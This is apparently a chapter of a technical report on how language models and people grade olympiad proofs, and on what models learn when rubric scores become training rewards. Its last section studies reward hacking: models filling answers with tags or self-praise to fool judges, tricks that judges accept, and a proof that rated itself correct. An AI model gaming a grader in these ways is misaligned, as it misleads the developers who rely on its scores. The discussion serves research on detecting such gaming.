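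Comparative judgement removes differences in severity between judges, because strict and lenient judges alike must pick one of two proofs. They don't need a marking scheme or an agreed meaning for a score of 4, and a proof that uses an unexpected method causes no special difficulty. In *Comparative judgement, proof summaries and proof comprehension*, Davies, Alcock and Jones (2020) had experts compare students' summaries of a proof and found the resulting scores reliable.

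Reliability depends mainly on the number of comparisons. In *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019) combined 49 assessments and found that each piece of work needs 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Comparing each of 100 proofs 12 times takes 600 comparisons, because each comparison involves two proofs. If judges read both proofs properly each time, they do 1,200 readings, compared with 200 if two graders each score every proof once.

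Judges of essays can often decide quickly from a general impression. Judges who compare proofs this way will tend to prefer the proof that looks better, and AI proofs can look good while glossing over the hardest step. Judges could save time by reusing their notes on each proof in later comparisons, but those comparisons would no longer be independent, and one overlooked error would affect every comparison that used the notes.

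Some reported reliabilities are also too high. To save work, many projects use a program that pairs pieces of work whose estimated values so far are similar. Bramley (2015), in *Investigating the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed with simulations that this pairing can inflate the reported reliability. It is safer to split the judges into two groups at random and check whether both groups produce the same ranking.

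The most serious limit of comparing proofs is that it only ranks them. The best of 100 proofs may still be wrong, and a judge who compares two failed attempts has no way to record that both failed. A team can address this by including some proofs with known scores. A new proof that regularly beats proofs scored 6 and does as well as those scored 7 is probably complete. But someone must first score the known proofs with a rubric, and a proof with a fatal error that most judges overlook will still rank among the good ones.

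Evidence from model judges suggests that comparing answers reduces disagreements about which systems are better. When Anand's judges compared pairs of chatbot answers instead of scoring them, the highest reliability a single judge could reach rose to 0.986. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than second. Showing every pair in both orders cancels out this effect but doubles the work. In the best-of-n experiment by Ma and colleagues, comparisons did worse than 0–7 scores based on a marking scheme.

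Comparative judgement therefore makes most sense for qualities that are hard to turn into rubric items, such as exposition. A team could first use a rubric to decide which proofs are correct, then have judges compare only the correct ones for clarity. Each comparison would be quicker because the judges would not have to search for errors.

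## Handing the rubric to a model grader

A model grader is typically an ordinary language model with a long prompt. Ma and colleagues built theirs, ProofGrader, on o3. The prompt contains the problem, a reference solution, a marking scheme and the proof to grade. If these conflict, the grader must put mathematical validity first, then any restrictions in the problem, then the marking scheme, and finally the reference solution. If a proof uses a different approach, the grader must match its steps to the marking-scheme items that serve the same purpose. It returns a whole number from 0 to 7, an explanation of how the points add up, and a list of errors.

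### Which documents the grader needs

Ma and colleagues had six models grade the 435 proofs in ProofBench with and without the reference solution and the marking scheme. The table shows each model's *mean absolute error*, the average distance in points between its score and the experts'.

| Grader | Both documents | Scheme only | Reference only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.68 |
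| GPT-5 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 1.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.14 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 2.74 | 2.84 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.50 | 1.91 |
| GPT-4o | 2.20 | 1.83 | 2.37 | 3.00 |

The choice of model mattered most, followed by the marking scheme. With both documents, o3 came within a point of the experts on 76.5% of proofs, compared with 49.5% when it had neither.

Adding a reference solution to the scheme helped only o3. The other five models did slightly worse with both documents than with the scheme alone, probably because the reference made every grader more generous, by 0.3 to 0.8 points on average. With only the scheme, o3 was 0.38 points too harsh, so the extra generosity brought its average very close to the experts'. Most of the others were already too generous. Developers should therefore test a new grader with and without the reference solution.

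Without either document, o3 overscored proofs worth 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. It also gave good proofs about 0.8 points less than it did with both documents, so its scores bunched in the middle. One proof of a 2022 Putnam problem relied on an inequality that fails for some of the numbers involved. o3 detected this error and gave the proof 1 when it had both documents, but described the proof as essentially correct and gave it 7 when it had neither.

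The documents matter most on problems that the grader can't solve. On problems where o3's own proofs scored 2 or less, o3 over-scored by 1.4 points on average when it graded without any documents.

### Instructions, repeated runs and extra stages

Model graders can treat a marking scheme as guidance or follow it strictly. Instructions to follow it strictly raised o3's error from 0.96 to 1.10, but lowered Gemini's from 1.34 to 1.23 and o4-mini's from 1.37 to 1.27. Ma and colleagues conclude that strong models can apply a scheme flexibly, while weaker ones need firmer guidance.

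Strict instructions may have lowered Gemini's and o4-mini's error simply by correcting their leniency, rather than by improving their judgement. The instructions lowered all three graders' average scores by 0.3 to 0.4 points. This moved Gemini and o4-mini closer to the experts because they had been too generous, but moved o3 further away because its average was already right. All three graders also became worse at ranking proofs of the same problem.

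A model can give the same proof different scores on different runs. ProofGrader therefore takes the median of five o3 runs, which reduced the error from 0.98, the average for a single run, to 0.93. The mean of the five runs ranked proofs better than the median, partly because it produces fewer ties, but its scores were within a point of the experts' less often (69.7% against 77.7%). For example, if an expert gives 3 and the five runs have a mean of 4.2 and a median of 4, only the median is within a point. The median is therefore better for reporting scores, and the mean for choosing among proofs.

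Both gains are small because repeated runs cancel only random errors.

Splitting the grading into stages had mixed results. In one version, the grader first listed the errors and decided whether the proof was correct, then chose a score. This reduced o4-mini's error from 1.37 to 1.25 but raised o3's from 0.96 to 1.07. In another version, the grader criticised its own assessment before giving a final verdict. This reduced o3's error slightly, from 1.11 to 1.06, but did not help o4-mini.

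### Grading proofs from the same family

The proofs in ProofBench came from o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, so Ma and colleagues could check how each graded its own work. All three made their largest errors on their own proofs, but only two over-scored those proofs. The table shows how far each grader's average was above or below the experts'.

| Grader | o3's proofs | Gemini's proofs | R1's proofs |
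|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.37 | +0.31 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.09 | +1.42 | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.23 | +0.96 | +0.99 |

R1's results are weak evidence of favouritism, since it graded Gemini's proofs almost as leniently as its own. All three graders were more lenient with Gemini's proofs than with o3's, so something about Gemini's writing may have inflated the scores from model graders in general.

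Gemini overscored its own proofs by enough to reverse a ranking. The experts' scores put o3 about a third of a point ahead of Gemini on average, whereas Gemini's scores would have put it more than a point ahead of o3.

### When the grader and the experts share a scheme

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote ProofBench's marking schemes, which the experts used to score the proofs. To see how much this mattered, Ma and colleagues had Gemini write new schemes from the same prompt and had o3 write another set. When o3 graded with the reference solution and the original schemes, its error was 0.96. The error rose to 1.16 with Gemini's new schemes and to 1.20 with o3's.

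With no scheme, o3's error was 1.33. The original schemes reduced it by 0.37 points, but the new ones reduced it by only 0.13 to 0.17. Using a different scheme from the experts' therefore removed more than half of the benefit.

Gemini's new schemes should be about as good as its old ones, because the same model wrote them from the same instructions. Much of the lost accuracy therefore probably comes from the grader no longer sharing a scheme with the experts. For example, the USEMO scheme for the divisor problem gives 3 points for proving that m is 1 or 3, but another reasonable scheme might give 4. A grader and an expert using these two schemes would differ by a point even if they agreed about every line of the proof. If both used the USEMO scheme, they would agree on the score, but that would not show whether 3 is the right score.

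Sharing a scheme is fine in a contest, where graders are supposed to apply the official one. It matters when a developer cites agreement as evidence that a model judges mathematics as well as an expert, and when new problems come with machine-written schemes that no expert has used. For those problems, an error of about 1.2 is a more realistic forecast than 0.96.

A team can measure how much the choice of scheme affects scores by having two experts score the same proofs with different schemes. If the experts' scores also differ by more than a point on average, the model grader's judgement is not the main problem. The effect should be smallest for complete proofs, which get 7 under any sensible scheme.

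### Partial credit

Mahdavi and colleagues designed RefGrader specifically to improve partial credit. It uses Gemini 2.5 Pro in five steps:

1. Group known solutions to the problem by approach.
2. Find the group closest to the proof.
3. Break a solution from that group into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. Divide 7 points among the main steps to make a marking scheme.
5. Grade the proof with the scheme.

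Steps 1, 3 and 4 don't depend on the proof, so a team needs to do them only once per problem.

The team tested several versions on the 385 AI solutions from two 2025 olympiads.

| Grader | Mean absolute error | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no reference | 2.32 | 0.36 |
| With the closest reference solution | 2.27 | 0.42 |
| With a scheme derived from it | 1.49 | 0.67 |
| With more points for ideas that are harder to find | 1.33 | 0.72 |
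| With points for intermediate results reached | 1.26 | 0.73 |

Giving every solution the average human score would have produced an error of about 1.87, and the single prompt did worse. It almost never gave a score below 3, so worthless solutions got substantial credit. But it separated solutions worth 6 or 7 from the rest quite well.

A model may therefore be useful for finding complete proofs but useless for scoring unfinished ones. To score an unfinished proof, the grader has to know how much work remains on the route the author chose, and the marking scheme supplies that information. Repeated sampling didn't consistently improve most versions, so the scheme's benefit didn't come simply from using more computation.

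Adding detail to the scheme did not always reduce the error. A version that combined the last two ways of allocating points had an error of 1.50, slightly worse than the plain scheme. The team suggests that the two conflict, because the difficulty of a step depends on the approach, while an intermediate result may not depend on it.

### Averages and single proofs

Google DeepMind's ProofAutoGrader looks much more reliable in one of its tests than model graders do in another. Luong and colleagues built it on Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it the problem, a reference solution and specific grading guidelines. It can give only scores of 7, 6, 1 or 0. Its average scores for 14 AI models had a correlation with the experts' averages of 0.96 on an easier set of problems and 0.93 on a harder one.

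They also made a test of 1,000 individual proofs, with roughly equal numbers of correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect ones. The most accurate grader, o3, chose the right category only 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. An experimental version of Gemini had the smallest average error, at 18.4% of the scale, or about 1.3 points.

The difference is partly because graders in the second test had no reference solution or guidelines, and partly because averaging reduces random error. If a grader's errors on single proofs are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 points, their average over 30 problems has a standard deviation of 2/√30, or about 0.37. Constant leniency also doesn't affect correlation.

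The 14 models were also easy to rank because their expert scores on the easier set ranged from 12% to 89%. Across 170 internal systems that Google developed while preparing for the IMO, the correlation on the harder problems was 0.87. Developers usually compare versions of one system, so 0.87 is probably a better guide for them. None of these correlations justifies trusting the grader's score for a particular proof, and Luong and colleagues recommend human verification for individual proofs.

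### Deciding only whether a proof is correct

In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, a separate team at Nvidia (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) studied graders that only pass or fail a proof. They tried three published prompts with two open-weight models on 204 proofs from 2025 competitions, and took the majority of five runs as each verdict. *Precision* is the share of passed proofs that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct proofs that pass.

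| Prompt | Qwen3-30B: precision / recall | GPT-OSS-120B: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| General check of each step | 18% / 100% | 42% / 95% |
| Written for the Open Proof Corpus | 23% / 100% | 46% / 99% |
| Requires every step to be rigorous | 58% / 87% | 94% / 45% |

With the first prompt, more than four out of five proofs that Qwen3 passed were wrong. With the third, few of the proofs that GPT-OSS passed were wrong, but it rejected more than half of the correct proofs. A published accuracy figure therefore applies to a specific combination of model and prompt.

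Adding a marking scheme to the second prompt made almost no difference on these proofs. The Nvidia team concludes that schemes help little, but in its ProofBench results, adding one raised Qwen3's precision from 39% to 61%, while recall fell from 91% to 85%. GPT-OSS's precision rose from 74% to 80% with no loss of recall. A scheme may matter less for pass/fail decisions, because the grader doesn't have to decide how much an incomplete proof is worth.

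When GPT-OSS checked ProofBench proofs one step at a time and passed only those in which it accepted every step, its precision rose from 74% to 89% but its recall fell from 79% to 36%. Under this rule, a correct proof fails if the grader wrongly rejects even one step.

Unlike Ma and colleagues, the team found no consistent advantage for 0–7 scores over pass/fail verdicts when choosing among several proofs. One likely reason is that the team averaged 32 verdicts for each proof, which turns pass/fail grading into a fine scale. A proof that passes 30 of the 32 checks ranks above one that passes 25.

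### What a benchmark accuracy means

A grader can score well on a test without understanding any mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues at Nvidia graded the test proofs in the Open Proof Corpus with a rule that failed any proof whose problem mentioned a triangle and passed the rest only if they contained three hyphens in a row. The rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It worked because models were bad at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, used the hyphens to separate sections.

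Errors in the human labels also limit how well the test can measure graders. On the same proofs, GPT-OSS-120B matched the labels 87.7% of the time. Two human judges agreed with each other 90.4% of the time, and a single judge was probably right about 95% of the time. The Nvidia team compares 87.7% with 90.4% and concludes that the test leaves strong graders little room to improve. The 95% estimate implies more room, though the test still couldn't distinguish a 96% accurate grader from a perfect one.

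A grader with high accuracy can still be useless when correct proofs are rare. In one test, GPT-5 graded 48 attempts by a weaker model at the two hardest problems of the 2025 USAMO. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 passed seven of them. Its verdicts were correct for about 85% of the attempts, yet every proof it passed was wrong. Giving it a reference solution didn't fix this, and neither did taking the majority verdict from five runs.

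Suppose a system writes 1,000 proofs, of which 50 are correct. If a grader passed all 50, and passed flawed proofs at the same rate as GPT-5 did (7 in 48), it would also pass about 139 of the 950 flawed ones. Only about a quarter of the proofs it passed would be correct.

### How model graders go wrong

ProofGrader scored 10.8% of proofs more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low. Ma and colleagues examined 50 proofs on which at least two of its five runs missed the experts' score by two or more points.

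ProofGrader gave high marks to some proofs that closely followed the structure of the marking scheme, with the expected sections and lemmas, even though their main claim was false. It also over-scored proofs that used advanced techniques without showing that they worked. One Gemini proof built an elaborate argument about paths that required the paths not to cross, but never showed that they don't.

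ProofGrader also misclassified fatal errors as small gaps. One R1 proof relied entirely on the claim that a certain expression is never negative, although simple examples make it negative. ProofGrader often treats such a claim as unjustified rather than false. It would help to instruct the grader to look for a counterexample before deciding that a step is merely unexplained.

On other proofs, it was too harsh. It sometimes counted a single mistake twice, first by withholding points for several items and then by deducting more for a major error. A proof that makes real progress can then score 0. The scheme should state either that deductions apply only to otherwise complete proofs, or that a mistake can't trigger a deduction if points have already been withheld for it.

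ProofGrader also required trivial justifications. One o3 solution to a 2023 USAMO geometry problem had a valid approach but mislabelled a point, and ProofGrader treated every later statement about angles and lines as unproved. In other cases, a model abandoned one approach and then gave a correct proof. Human graders marked the final proof, while ProofGrader penalised the abandoned attempt.

Google's ProofAutoGrader had similar faults. Luong and colleagues describe a proof that derived B ≥ C from A ≥ B and A ≥ C, which doesn't follow. The grader missed the error. It also rejected an unusual geometry solution whose key lemma left out a condition. Adding the condition immediately fixed the proof, and the human grader gave the solution 6.

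### Graders from 2026

Ospanov and colleagues tested newer models on their 48 USAMO proofs with human-planted errors. None of the 14 models in the main comparison reached a weighted kappa of 0.70 with the experts' scores, even when given a reference solution and a marking scheme. The two experts had reached 0.76 with each other. Without those documents, the best model reached 0.53.

The team also had the grader write a case for each score from 0 to 7 and rate how fair each case was. The grader returned most often to the scores with the highest average ratings, after adding a bonus for scores it had tried less often. The table compares this method with a majority vote over 16 ordinary runs, using models released between late 2025 and April 2026. "Bias" is how far the grader's average score was above or below the experts'.

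| Grader | Majority vote: kappa / bias | Arguing for each score: kappa / bias |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 / −0.62 | 0.66 / −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 / +1.38 | 0.63 / +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 / +1.81 | 0.57 / −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 / +2.15 | 0.35 / +0.20 |

The new method removed most of Gemini's and Kimi's leniency, although Kimi's scores still agreed poorly with the experts'. It made Qwen too severe and hardly changed DeepSeek's grading. It needs a reference solution and a grading scheme, so it doesn't help with open research problems.

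These proofs are official solutions with errors inserted. A flawed proof that otherwise matches the reference almost word for word may be especially likely to fool a model, so the graders might do better on ordinary AI proofs. Models released later in 2026 might do better on both kinds of proof.

Model graders have nevertheless remained lenient towards polished but flawed proofs from 2025 into 2026, and most of those in *QEDBENCH* were too generous. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which describes a system for solving competition problems, warns that ProofAutoGrader can be less accurate on AI-written proofs. Human graders scored some of the system's runs, and the paper treats a gap between their scores and the model grader's as a possible sign that the system has learned to satisfy the grader instead of solving the problem.

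Model graders have also remained too strict. In the computer science course that Mahinpei and colleagues studied, the model agreed with the graduate assistants about the quality of solutions only 67% of the time, compared with 87% between the graduate and undergraduate assistants. On the last part of the question, the model's agreement with the graduate assistants fell to 33%. It marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for using a different approach from the instructor's.

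### An acceptance test

A team should test the exact combination of model, prompt and documents it plans to use, on problems that weren't used to write the prompt. The problems should be newer than the model's training data, because a grader that has seen the official solution may do unusually well. Two experts should score each proof independently, without seeing a model's judgement. How much they disagree gives the team a realistic standard for the grader. For some of the problems, the grader should use a different marking scheme from the experts.

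**Planted errors** show what the grader overlooks. The team takes correct proofs, makes a damaged copy of each, and has the grader score both without telling it that they are related. The grader passes only if it lowers the score by roughly the right amount and identifies the planted fault in its explanation. Some copies should contain only a harmless omission, to catch graders that deduct points for any change. The team should also reword the proofs so that the grader can't find the error by comparing the text with the reference solution.

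**Valid unusual proofs**, which should all get 7, test for the opposite mistake of marking down correct work. For the divisor problem, the team could give the grader a scheme that covers only the factoring argument, then ask it to score a correct proof that counts primes. Geometry proofs by long calculation and proofs that begin with an abandoned attempt are also good candidates.

The team should report errors separately for proofs that experts scored 0, 1–3, 4–6 and 7. Suppose 70 of 100 proofs are worth 0, and ten each are worth 2, 5 and 7. A grader scores every 0 and 7 correctly, but gives 5 to the proofs worth 2 and 7 to the proofs worth 5. Its mean absolute error is only 0.5, which looks better than ProofGrader's 0.93, but it misgrades every partial proof, and half of the proofs it scores 7 are worth only 5.

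It also helps to compare a model grader with one that gives every proof 0. In one test by Ma and colleagues, two weak models' proofs averaged about 0.85 points, so the all-zero grader's error would have been about 0.85. R1's error with both documents was only slightly lower, at 0.75, and o3's error with neither was 1.76.

If the team will use the grader to decide which problems to announce as solved, the most important figure is how often it passes a flawed proof. Measuring this takes many flawed proofs. If a grader passes none of 60, its true rate of false passes could still be as high as about 5%, and it would have to pass none of about 150 to bring that limit down to 2%. Sixteen attempts at the same problem also provide less evidence than attempts at sixteen different problems, because they may share an error that the grader misses.

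A grader that does well still needs a rule for when a person must look. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) treats the model's scores as proposals. The system should flag uncertain, inconsistent or incomplete cases, and the instructor makes the final decision. For AI proofs, a person should read any proof that meets one of these conditions:

- The team plans to announce that it solves a problem.
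- Two runs of the grader differ by more than a point or fall in different score bands.
- The proof takes a route that the marking scheme doesn't cover.
- An essential step depends on a citation that the grader couldn't check.

A person should also read a random sample of the remaining proofs, perhaps one in twenty, because grading runs that agree may all contain the same error.

The team should repeat the test whenever it changes the grader's model or prompt, or starts grading proofs from a new system, because a grader that passes the test on one system's proofs may fail it on a stronger system's.

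## What models learn to write when the rubric is the reward

An acceptance test checks a grader on the proofs that today's systems write. During training, each update changes the system, so the grader may soon face kinds of bad proof that the test didn't include.

### How a score changes a model

Training a model on scores is a form of *reinforcement learning*. Most of the projects below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which repeats these steps:

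1. The model writes several proofs of the same problem.
2. A grader scores each proof.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each proof's *advantage*.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that proofs with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

If a model fails a problem on all eight attempts, a pass/fail grader gives each attempt 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. A grader with a 0–7 scale might give the same attempts 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 0, 0 and 1. The average is then 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.70, so the best attempt has an advantage of about 2.

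The model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned that attempt its two points, whether that was proving a useful lemma or naming theorems, which a good marking scheme doesn't reward. The algorithm doesn't identify which sentences earned the points, so it makes the whole text more likely, including the headings, the tone and any false claim the grader missed.

| Scores of the eight proofs | Highest advantage | Lowest advantage |
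|---|---|---|
| Eight 0s | 0 | 0 |
| Seven 0s and a 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| Seven 0s and a 7 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1 | 1.98 | −0.90 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 0, 0, 7 | 2.52 | −0.62 |
| Seven 7s and a 6 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

Because of the division, a single point for a trivial remark can have as much influence as a complete proof if every other attempt scores 0. In the group with one complete proof, the attempt that scored 2 has an advantage of only 0.28. Partial credit therefore matters most on problems that the model can't yet solve. A designer who worries about this can leave out the division, which gives a lone 1 among 0s an advantage of 0.875 and a lone 7 an advantage of 6.125.

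A grader's severity usually cancels out, since taking a point off every proof in a group doesn't change their advantages. The *QED-Nano* team therefore chose its training grader by comparing advantages instead of raw scores.

Teams also choose problems on which the scores will vary. Nvidia's Nemotron team kept 9,597 problems that its model solved in one, two or three of four attempts, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. When a model makes more attempts at each problem, it fails every attempt on fewer problems. The QED-Nano team found that only 2–3% of problems had no successful attempt out of 16.

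Ma and colleagues argue that fine-grained scores make a better reward than pass/fail verdicts. In one of their examples, experts gave 6 out of 7 to a proof of a 2025 IMO problem, but a binary grader failed it because of one incorrect inequality and one false side claim. A model trained on that verdict would learn to avoid a nearly complete proof as much as a worthless one.

### Rewarding an honest opinion of the proof

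*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used a coarser scale. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a generally correct proof with minor errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or severe omission scores 0. The model had no marking schemes to follow, but it received the grading instructions before it wrote.

The team first trained a model grader, the verifier, on proofs that mathematicians had scored, giving it a higher reward the closer its score was to theirs. The verifier could therefore be rewarded for correctly giving a flawed proof 0 even if it invented the fault. To close this loophole, the team trained another model to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the checker's mark, so a report full of invented faults earned nothing.

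The average mark for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores were as accurate as before. However, the same checker supplied both the marks and the reward, so some of the increase may come from reports that the checker marks higher but that are no more truthful.

The model that wrote proofs also had to evaluate its own work. Its reward, provided that it used the required format, was

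0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own rating × quality of its self-evaluation).

The table shows the highest reward that the model can get for several combinations of score and self-rating.

| Verifier's score | Model's own rating | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model whose proof fails can get a reward of 0.24 if it admits the failure, but gets nothing if it claims success. If a proof can only be right or wrong, claiming that it is right gives a higher expected reward when the chance that it is right is above 50%. The threshold is the same on a scale that adds a point for a correct proof and deducts one for a wrong proof.

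Shao and colleagues' reward for accurate self-assessment may have worked. When they asked a model without this training to write and judge a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They report that the finished model typically identified the real faults in its proofs of problems it had not fully solved. They don't compare it with a model trained only on the proof's score, so the improvement could have another cause.

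In the last two rounds of training, models replaced human experts in labelling new proofs. They labelled a proof 1 if repeated checks found no fault that the checker confirmed. Shao and colleagues say these labels agreed well with experts' judgements. Still, if every check misses the same kind of fault, the next verifier learns to accept it.

The Nemotron team largely copied this reward design in 2026 but dropped the reward for self-evaluation. Its system scored 30 out of 42 at that year's IMO, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. A model can evidently reach gold-medal level without being rewarded for honest self-evaluation, but the score doesn't show how openly gaps were disclosed in its failed proofs.

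### Rewarding points on a marking scheme

QED-Nano has 4 billion parameters, compared with 685 billion for DeepSeekMath-V2. It first learned to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then trained on problems with marking schemes that Gemini 3 Pro wrote using the method of Ma and colleagues. During this second stage, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, graded QED-Nano's proofs.

The team tested five grading prompts on 438 human-graded solutions. The prompt with instructions to follow the scheme strictly had the smallest average error in its advantages, 1.21 points, compared with 1.43 for a more flexible version. Adding a reference solution made the grader slightly worse on another test, so the team left it out.

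| Test | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofBench | 19.5% | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| IMO-ProofBench | 20.4% | 39.5% | 40.0% |
| Final answers only | 55.8% | 57.5% | 67.5% |

Reinforcement learning raised the ProofBench score by more than 11 points but hardly changed the score on IMO-ProofBench, another set of olympiad problems. The same method produced the marking schemes for ProofBench and for training, so the model may partly have learned what such schemes reward. That can't be the whole explanation, because its accuracy on final answers, which need no marking scheme, also rose by 10 points.

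Some of the training schemes reward fragments of a solution. One problem asks how many pairs of grid paths between given points never meet. The answer is the total number of pairs minus the number that meet, 4,900 − 3,150 = 1,750. A model that only writes the right formula and evaluates it can earn four points: one for the total, one for a term in the formula, one for evaluating that term and one for the answer. The scheme also deducts a point for giving no justification, so the solution might score 3. A grader who instead deducts that point from full marks would give it 6.

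The same scheme awards a point for finding the total number of pairs, but gives no credit for finding that total without further progress. If the grader sometimes awards the point, that point may be the only difference in score between failed attempts, and the model then learns from an inconsistency in the scheme.

### Evidence from trained proof writers

To check whether the model was exploiting Gemini 3 Pro, the grader used for evaluation, an experienced member of the QED-Nano team scored a sample of proofs and compared the results with Gemini's scores. The team found no clear evidence of exploitation, although Gemini sometimes gave slightly higher scores than the person did.

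This check was limited because the model had trained with GPT-OSS-20B as its grader, not Gemini. A habit that fooled only the training grader wouldn't make Gemini's grades differ from the human reader's. The reader also declined to check one long coordinate proof in full, and wrote that they would trust the model grader's verdict on it. An error could easily go unnoticed in a long calculation like this.

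QED-Nano strongly tends to approach geometry problems by calculation. Its reward may encourage this, since a long calculation can produce many of the intermediate results that a grading scheme lists. But other models often attempt similar calculations, and the team doesn't consider QED-Nano's to be deliberate exploitation.

The evidence on length is also mixed. Reinforcement learning lengthened responses when it started from the original model, but shortened them when it started from the model that had imitated DeepSeekMath-V2. The second model had learned to write responses of hundreds of thousands of tokens (short pieces of text), especially when it was failing. These lengths include the model's reasoning and its final proof, so they don't show that graders reward padding.

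Some text in the proofs could easily influence a grader. One QED-Nano solution ended with a paragraph that called the solution "completely correct" and gave it the top score. The model was running inside a program that prompts it to evaluate its own work, so the paragraph isn't evidence that the model had learned to flatter graders. Developers should still remove such text before grading, because training will reinforce it if it ever raises a score.

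Mahdavi and colleagues at Nvidia used reinforcement learning to train a model to grade proofs better. Of the proofs it accepted, the share that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. On a separate test using problems with final answers, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer barely changed, from 60% to 63%, and the grader accepted far fewer of the solutions with right answers. The team suspects that the grader mainly learned to notice missing justifications, not to follow the mathematics better. A model trained against such a grader could raise its score by adding sentences that look like justifications.

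### Exploits on other tasks

The clearest examples of exploitation come from tasks other than proof writing. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems, with a small language model judging the answers. The judge's scores rose sharply while real accuracy peaked early, and the model began to fill its answers with brackets and HTML tags. A penalty for moving too far from the original model prevented the worst of this. QED-Nano was trained without such a penalty.

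In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on similar problems with 12 pairings of model and judge. The judges accepted more and more answers, but accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points. Within a family of models, larger judges were fooled less badly.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which flaw a model will exploit first. Some judges of final answers accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. The model can learn such a trick only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. The expected number of rewarded examples per update is

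number of answers × chance that the model uses the trick × chance that the judge accepts it.

A trick that earns credit only some of the time can be more urgent to fix than one that always works, because the model may use it far more often. If a model writes 1,024 proofs per update, uses a certain empty phrase in 2% of them, and gets credit for the phrase 30% of the time, the phrase is rewarded about six times per update. A trick that always works but appears in one proof in 10,000 is rewarded about once every ten updates.

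In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the model first adopted the trick for which this product was highest, but in only six was that also the trick the judge accepted most often. Exploitation occurred in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones. On hard problems, an accepted trick is often the only success in its group, so it gets a large advantage. However, the researchers had taught the model these tricks beforehand, and without that preparation it exploited none in 300 updates.

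Self-praise can also earn reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to a judge of health advice and of responses to instructions. One bias gave a bonus to answers containing self-praise. Normal training raised a model's health score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with this bonus lowered it to 36.1.

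Models usually picked up a bias sooner if the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. On the instruction task, they picked up a bias towards certain words after about 116 updates and a bias towards self-praise after about 478. Theorem names and neat headings often appear in good proofs, so a proof-writing model might pick up a bias towards them quickly, but nobody tested this here.

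These results don't carry over directly to proofs. A grader that has to justify each point it awards won't give 7 points to an answer that is just a bracket. Successful exploits in proofs are more likely to look like ordinary mathematics, so they would be harder to spot than HTML tags. Examples include a false lemma where the proof needs one, or a citation to a paper that the grader can't open.

### Why AI proofs skip the hardest steps

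Abouzaid and colleagues reported that First Proof's referees often found careful routine steps next to a vague argument at the hardest point. The rewards used in training may be the cause. If a grader always notices a missing line of algebra but can't follow the main argument, a model trained on its scores would probably learn to write out the algebra and be vague about the rest.

That explanation is a conjecture, because First Proof tested finished systems and developers disclose little about how they train the strongest models. There are also simpler explanations. A system that can do everything except the hardest step will write a detailed proof with a gap at that step, whatever its reward was. Models may also have learned phrases such as "by standard arguments" from human papers.

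The closest experimental evidence comes from problems with final answers. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied a model whose reward depended only on its answer. Some of its solutions jumped to the right answer from confused or invalid reasoning. The team calls these jumps "miracle steps". The model could often recall the answers to these problems without reasoning, so jumping to the answer was an easy way to earn the reward.

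When the team replaced this reward with one based on a rubric for the whole solution, miracle steps fell by 71%. The model also found at least one properly reasoned solution within 1,024 attempts for 62.6% of a set of competition problems, up from 26.7%. The choice of reward can therefore change how often a model skips reasoning. The experiment doesn't show that rubric rewards produce the particular gaps that First Proof's referees saw.

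The QED-Nano paper gives a similar example, in which the original model and QED-Nano had to find all polynomials that satisfy an equation. The original model tested small cases and guessed the right answer, and the human evaluator gave it 1 out of 7. QED-Nano wrote a real argument but missed some of the solutions, and got 4. The evaluator blamed the original model's obvious flaws on too much training for final answers, which is an expert's opinion rather than the result of a controlled test.

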